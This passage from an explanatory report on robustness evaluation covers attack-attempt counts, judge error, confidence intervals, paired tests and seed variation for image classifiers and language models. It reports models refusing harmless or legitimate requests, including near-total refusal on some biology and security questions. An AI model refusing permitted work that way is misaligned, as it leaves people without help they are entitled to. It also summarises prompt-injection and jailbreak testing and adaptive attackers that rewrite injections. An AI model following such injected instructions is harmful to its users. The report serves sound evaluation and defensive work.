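An evaluator can divide 8,000 attempts into 200 on each of 40 cases, as in the coding test, or one on each of 8,000 cases. Making 200 attempts per case shows how much persistence helps an attacker, but the 40 cases may not represent the work that users give the model. Making one attempt per case gives a much better estimate of the average success rate across situations but no information about persistence. Anthropic's browser test is in between, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments.

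When many attempts are made on few scenarios, a handful of successful attacks can reverse the ranking of two models as the number of attempts grows. In the computer-use test, which made 2,800 attempts per model (200 on each of 14 scenarios), attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice, in two different scenarios, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore has the lower attack success rate at one attempt (0.07% against 0.18%) but the higher rate at 200 (two scenarios against one). Anthropic considers the difference in successful attempts indistinguishable from noise, and the difference in scenarios is no more reliable.

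Noise probably also explains why a safeguard sometimes seems to help attackers. Anthropic's prompt-injection probes inspect what an agent reads and flag suspicious content. With the probes on, the first attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 without reasoning rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from four to seven.

### Attack computation and model size

Attempt counts leave out the computation used in each attempt. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) measured this computation directly, using automated attacks on two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, each in a range of sizes. Most of the tasks were classification, such as recognizing spam, but the paper also tested Qwen2.5 on StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. In the paper's plots, attack success rises as the attacker uses more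 computation, much like the effort curves for image classifiers.

Attack success rose smoothly for both undefended and adversarially trained models. Among models without safety training, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. In the Claude tests, too, more capable models were not always more robust. Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Opus 5, was more robust in coding and in the browser but less robust in computer use.

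Howe and colleagues also plotted the computation an attacker needs for a fixed success rate against the computation the defender uses for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the slope was below 1, so attack success rises if both sides double their computation. A slope of 0.5, for instance, would mean that when the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much as before (2^0.5) to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the result may not hold for today's much larger systems. The result also doesn't show that defence is hopeless, since adversarial training is only one defence and a commercial provider can also limit queries or block accounts.

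A smooth curve over the measured range doesn't show that success rates at a few attempts can predict those at many. For example, suppose an evaluator knew only the first two Opus 4.5 results, 4.7% at one attempt and 33.6% at ten. One explanation is that 39% of the cases are unbreakable and each attempt on the others succeeds 7.7% of the time. Another is that vulnerability varies gradually from case to case, following a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1). Both fit the two results, but the first predicts 61% at 100 attempts and the second predicts 85%. The measured value was 63%, close to the first prediction, but the evaluator could not have told from the first two results which explanation was better.

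Rare weaknesses make extrapolation riskier still. If attacks on a quarter of all cases have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, those cases add only 0.25 percentage points to the success rate at 100 attempts, but 16 points at 10,000. An evaluator who stopped at 100 would see the curve seem to level off. Automated attackers can make 10,000 attempts, so a flat curve at 100 is weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

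### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A program can check whether an image classifier's label is wrong. It can often check whether a prompt injection succeeded too, because success usually means a visible action such as sending a file. Anthropic's browser test, for example, has a checking program in each environment. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the evaluator has to decide whether an answer really helps with something harmful, and usually leaves thousands of such decisions to another language model.

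Let f be the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and m the share of real successes that it misses. The measured rate for one attempt is

q = p·(1 − m) + (1 − p)·f, which gives p = (q − f)/(1 − m − f)

A judge's false successes add up over repeated attempts. If it wrongly marks a fraction f = 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, a model that no attack breaks would appear to have a success rate of 39% after 100 attempts. Missed successes distort the result less. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1% and the judge misses a fifth of the successes, the measured rate after 100 attempts is 55% instead of 63%. When the true rate per attempt is near 0.1%, even a judge that is right 99.5% of the time reports mostly false successes. People should therefore check the reported successes by hand, which is feasible when there are few. They should also read a sample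 of the attempts marked as failures to look for missed successes.

Mistakes in the set-up can matter as much as the judge. Gray Swan found that a changed default setting had let the models reason before answering in some earlier runs labelled "without thinking". Anthropic corrected those results in September.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe from jailbreaks, so attack success is hard to interpret without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Anthropic measures both kinds of refusal in its coding agent, Claude Code, using 61 malicious requests and 61 that are harmless or have legitimate uses, and running each one ten times. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious requests, but Mythos 5 helped with 99.0% of the others and Sonnet 5 with 96.9%. Opus 5 helped with the largest share of the non-malicious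 requests, 99.7%, and refused the smallest share of the malicious ones, 83.6%.

The same tension appears between model generations. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often among the models tested and refused malicious ones least often.

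An average refusal rate can be low even when a model refuses most questions on some subjects. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be true because few sessions concern those subjects, but a biologist would learn little from the first about how often Fable 5 would refuse their questions.

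For prompt injection, the matching drawback is unfinished work. An agent that stops whenever an email contains an instruction can't be hijacked by email, but it will also fail to complete many legitimate email tasks. In the browser test, Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which also block risky actions, cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. The value of that reduction depends on how many legitimate actions the safeguards block.

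An evaluator can restore the link to clean accuracy by counting a case as passed only if the agent finishes the user's task and ignores every injected instruction. With no attack, the pass rate is the ordinary task success rate, which needless refusals lower. Suppose one agent finishes 90% of tasks and attacks on it succeed 5% of the time, while another finishes 60% and attacks on it succeed 0.1% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the agents pass 85.5% and 59.9% of cases. A bank might still choose the second agent, because an unfinished task harms it far less than a stolen file, so the evaluator should also publish the task success and attack success rates separately.

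## Sampling error and the contents of a complete report

The robust accuracies in the preceding sections come from a limited number of test inputs, often 1,000 or fewer. A different 1,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different figure, because more or fewer of them would lie close to the decision boundary. If two models score 50% and 52%, the evaluator has to show that the difference is more than sampling error.

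### Intervals for one budget and for the whole curve

At a fixed budget and with a fixed attack, each image either survives or doesn't. Measured robust accuracy R̂ therefore behaves like the share of heads in N coin tosses, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

R̂ ± 1.96 · √(R̂(1 − R̂)/N)

The formula fails when the measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If an attack breaks all 1,000 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, but an exact binomial calculation still allows an accuracy of up to 0.4%. The interval estimates accuracy on new images from the same source. Someone who attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images knows that attack's exact result on the test set and needs the interval only to generalize beyond it.

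An interval for each budget misses 5% of the time at that budget, so the chance that at least one of them misses somewhere along the curve is higher. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for the whole curve at once. It applies to any empirical distribution function, and the measured curve is one minus such a function. Let A(ε) be the accuracy that the same attack would leave on an unlimited supply of similar images. Then

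probability that |R̂(ε) − A(ε)| > t at any ε ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / (2N)).

| Images | Margin at one budget, near 50% | Margin for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.3 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.4 |

Neither margin covers the error from using a weak attack, which can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 networks with 51.31% robust accuracy at 8/255 under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. That gap is about nine times the sampling margin for 10,000 images, and testing on more images wouldn't reduce it.

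A weak attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, because true robust accuracy can't be higher than A(ε). With sampling error included, a measured 50% on 1,000 images therefore supports the claim that true robust accuracy is at most about 53%. Claiming that it is at least 47% would require certificates.

Randomness in the attack seems to matter little, at least for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models, and each model's robust accuracy barely changed. They also found that a model's clean accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images, between versions of the same software.

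### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose two models have 52% and 50% robust accuracy at the same budget. If the evaluator tested each on its own 1,000 images, the margin for the 2-point difference is about ±4.4 points, and the lead could easily be chance. If both models faced the same images, the evaluator can also count how often they disagreed:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
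|---|---|---|
| First model right | 480 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 20 | 460 |

The 940 images on which the models agree give no information about which is more robust. McNemar's test uses only the other 60. If the models were equally robust, each of those images would be equally likely to favour either one, and 60 coin tosses split 40 to 20 or more unevenly with a probability of only about 0.01. With b and c for the two counts of disagreement, the interval for the difference is

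(b − c)/N ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which gives 2.0 ± 1.5 points.

The same 2-point difference could come from 160 images that only the first model classifies correctly and 140 that only the second does. The margin would then be ±3.4 points and the probability about 0.25. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each image to tell the cases apart.

Pairing also saves computation. If two models disagree on 6% of images, about 2,300 shared images are enough for a margin of ±1 point. With separate samples, each model would need about 19,200 images, nearly twice the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

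Many leaderboard differences are too small for any test to confirm. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the models ranked 38th to 56th all have between 56.17% and 58.09% robust accuracy. The 38th and 39th are 0.05 percentage points apart, or five images in 10,000. A net difference of five images can't reach the usual 5% significance level in an exact McNemar test, regardless of how many images only one of the two models classifies correctly.

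An evaluator who tests at ten budgets has ten chances to find a significant difference by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.005, which the 40–20 split would not meet. Naming one main budget in advance avoids the need for a correction. For an area, a mean distance or the budget at which two curves cross, the evaluator can use a bootstrap: draw 1,000 images from the original 1,000 with replacement, recalculate both curves, repeat this a few thousand times, and report the range of the middle 95% of results.

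### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular networks, which is enough for someone choosing between two sets of published weights. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another also needs to know how much each method's robust accuracy varies across random seeds.

For adversarially trained networks, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs is often around half a point. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 four times with one method. The standard deviation was 0.27 points for clean accuracy and 0.61 for robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, using a version of AutoAttack that changes only a few pixels. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training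 with Self-Distillation* (2025) reported the lowest figure, 0.15 points over five runs, on a version of CIFAR-100 with far fewer images in some classes than in others.

If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by a point or more about 16% of the time. A one-point gain from one run of each method is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

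With few runs, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, and the interval for the average has to allow for that:

average ± t · s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation over n runs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The value of t is 4.30 for three runs, 3.18 for four and 2.78 for five. If s is 0.5 points, the corresponding margins are ±1.2, ±0.8 and ±0.6 points.

The ranking of two defences can reverse when more seeds are added. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences for language models with public weights, using a score for harmful behaviour after an attack, where lower is better. With the first seed, RepNoise scored 15.74 and BECON 27.47 in one attack configuration. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON stayed below 25. Averaged over the three seeds, BECON is better, at 25.55 against 32.33 for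 RepNoise. This ranking is also uncertain, because the t-interval for RepNoise is about ±37 points.

Le and Cao argue that seed variation casts doubt on much of the research on certified robustness. They list 11 papers from 2019 to 2026 that claim gains of 2 to 10 points in certified accuracy without reporting confidence intervals. They found standard deviations between seeds of 28.9 points on MNIST and up to 11.8 points on a task of recognizing frost in photographs of Mars.

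The missing intervals are a fault, but these standard deviations probably don't apply to the 11 papers. Le and Cao used small networks with ordinary training, whose certified accuracy falls very steeply as the budget grows. On MNIST, the average fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that slope, shifting the curve sideways by 0.001 changes accuracy by about 30 points, so a modest difference in distances between seeds becomes a very large difference in accuracy at a single budget. Plotting a curve for each seed would show this.

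A developer could train several networks from different seeds and keep the most robust, since users get only that one. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune. Their networks' results on two halves of the test images agreed closely on MNIST, but the correlation was as low as 0.311 on the Mars photographs. The seed that gives the best result on the test images may therefore not give the best result on new ones, although with only 50 images in each half, sampling noise alone would weaken the correlation.

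Picking the best of several results also inflates the reported figure. If five equally good runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will be about 0.6 points above their true average. Choosing a checkpoint on the test set has the same effect, though Rice and colleagues found a bias of only 0.2 points, probably because checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes.

### What a complete report contains

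Carlini and colleagues give most of the following items in their recommendations for evaluators. The statistics and the distance for each input are additions.

1. State the threat model, so that others know what would refute the claim. This also protects the defender, because an attack that uses another norm or a larger budget doesn't refute the claim. If the defence relies on a secret, explain why an attacker can't extract it through queries and how the owner would replace it after a leak.
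2. Give the norm, the budget and the pixel scale together, as in "ℓ∞, 8/255, values from 0 to 1". A mistake about the scale changes the budget by a factor of 255. Under ℓ0, say whether the budget counts pixels or colour values.
3. Give clean accuracy, and next to it the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Bunzel points out that a reader who sees only "84%" can't tell whether robustness cost two points or ten. If the model can refuse to classify suspicious inputs, show how clean accuracy falls as it refuses more of them.
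4. Report robust accuracy on a grid of budgets that starts at zero, passes the training budget and continues until accuracy collapses. Small budgets can reveal that two curves cross, budgets just above the training budget can reveal overfitting to it, and the largest ones test the attack.
5. Name each attack, its software library and version, all its settings and the number of queries per image, because versions of the same attack can differ greatly, as Cinà and colleagues found. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of similar ones.
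6. Count an input as broken if any of the attacks broke it, because one successful attack is enough.
7. Plot accuracy against iterations or queries for at least one budget, to show whether the attack had converged.
8. Give the number of test inputs, how the evaluator chose them, the intervals, the number of training runs and the rule for choosing the checkpoint. Explain every "±", because it can mean a confidence interval or a standard deviation between seeds. In Rice and colleagues' tables it describes the last five epochs of a single run.
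9. Publish the distance found for each input, the code, and the weights of the model that the evaluator tested. With the distances, other researchers can redraw the curve at any budget, run a paired test against their own model, and add a new attack by keeping the smaller distance for each input.

Code and weights matter because few people re-test a defence. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They also report that the team examining the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

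The next table is an example of the central part of such a report, with invented numbers. It compares a new CIFAR-10 classifier, trained at 8/255, with an older one. Both were evaluated under untargeted white-box ℓ∞ attacks on the same 1,000 randomly chosen test images, with 12,000 queries per image.

| Budget | New model | New model after 6,000 queries | Older model | Images only the new / only the older model got right | Difference (points) |
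|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% ± 2.0 | 88.0% | 90.0% | 15 / 35 | −2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 2/255 | 78.0% ± 2.6 | 78.1% | 78.5% | 30 / 35 | −0.5 ± 1.6 |
| 4/255 | 67.0% ± 2.9 | 67.2% | 65.5% | 45 / 30 | +1.5 ± 1.7 |
| 8/255 | 46.0% ± 3.1 | 46.3% | 42.0% | 70 / 30 | +4.0 ± 1.9 |
| 12/255 | 24.0% ± 2.6 | 24.4% | 19.0% | 75 / 25 | +5.0 ± 1.9 |
| 16/255 | 8.0% ± 1.7 | 8.3% | 6.0% | 30 / 10 | +2.0 ± 1.2 |
| 32/255 | 0.0% (at most 0.4%) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 / 0 | 0.0 |

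The older model is better on clean images, and the new one is better from 8/255 upwards. The measured curves cross between 2/255 and 4/255, but the differences at both budgets are within their margins of error, so the true crossing could be anywhere between 0 and 8/255. Doubling the number of queries lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the attack had nearly converged.

For a language model, the report would give the success rate on ordinary tasks instead of clean accuracy, and attack success at several attempt counts instead of the grid. It would also describe who or what writes the attacks, whether that attacker adapts to the defence, who judges success, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. The confidence intervals have to treat each test case, not each attempt, as one observation. With 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, if about half the scenarios are broken, the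 margin of error on that share is about ±15 points. Treating the 8,000 attempts as independent would understate it as ±1.1 points.

### The cost of a full report

Measuring a whole curve needn't take much more computation than measuring one point. The minimum-norm ensembles of Scionis and colleagues use at most 12,000 queries per image to measure the curve, compared with up to about 7,500 for AutoAttack at a single budget.

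Developers who compare many candidates can save more queries by rejecting some early. Scionis and colleagues propose dropping a candidate if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's full curve. In their example, the candidate had 36.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 at that stage, compared with 66.7% for the established model. Rejecting 12 of 20 candidates this way would reduce the total from 240,000 queries per image to 144,000.

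The shortcut can only reject candidates, because one that is ahead after 4,000 queries may fall behind later. If a candidate is ahead, the evaluator can continue the same run to 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Sampling error can't explain a 30-point gap between two curves on 1,000 images, but it could explain a gap of a point or two, in which case the developer should check the paired interval before discarding the candidate.

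Repeated training is less practical, since five seeds take five times the computation of one. A reasonable compromise is to repeat only the comparisons that are close or surprising. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reran both methods in the two configurations where the competing method had appeared to perform better.

### What papers and leaderboards report

In July 2026, Bunzel wrote that the standard way to present a new robust model is to give two numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. As of April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard follows this pattern. It also includes the best result from any known attack, a warning where AutoAttack may be unreliable, and whether the developers used extra training data. It does not include confidence intervals, variation across seeds or results at other attack budgets.

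Some recent papers come closer to a complete report, but few include everything. Redgrave and Czajka tested at four budgets and noted that many other papers use only one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images, so its accuracies near 50% have a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* covers several budgets with three training seeds. Scionis and colleagues publish whole curves, but their tables of robust accuracy on 1,000 images have no confidence intervals.

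*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, has the most careful statistics of these recent papers. It reports bootstrap and binomial intervals and corrects for 21 comparisons. However, its five seeds vary the choice of data and the attack's starting point, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The ten leaderboard models it tests also have reference results only at 8/255.

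For language models, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) comes close to a complete report. It reports averages, standard deviations and t-intervals for task success and attack success over four training runs of its basic prompt-injection detector. It also tests an adaptive attack in which another language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, seeing each time whether the previous version worked.

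These examples show that reporting several budgets or several seeds is practical, but they are too few to show how common it has become. To find out, someone would have to repeat the count that Risse and colleagues made for 2019 and 2020, using recent papers.
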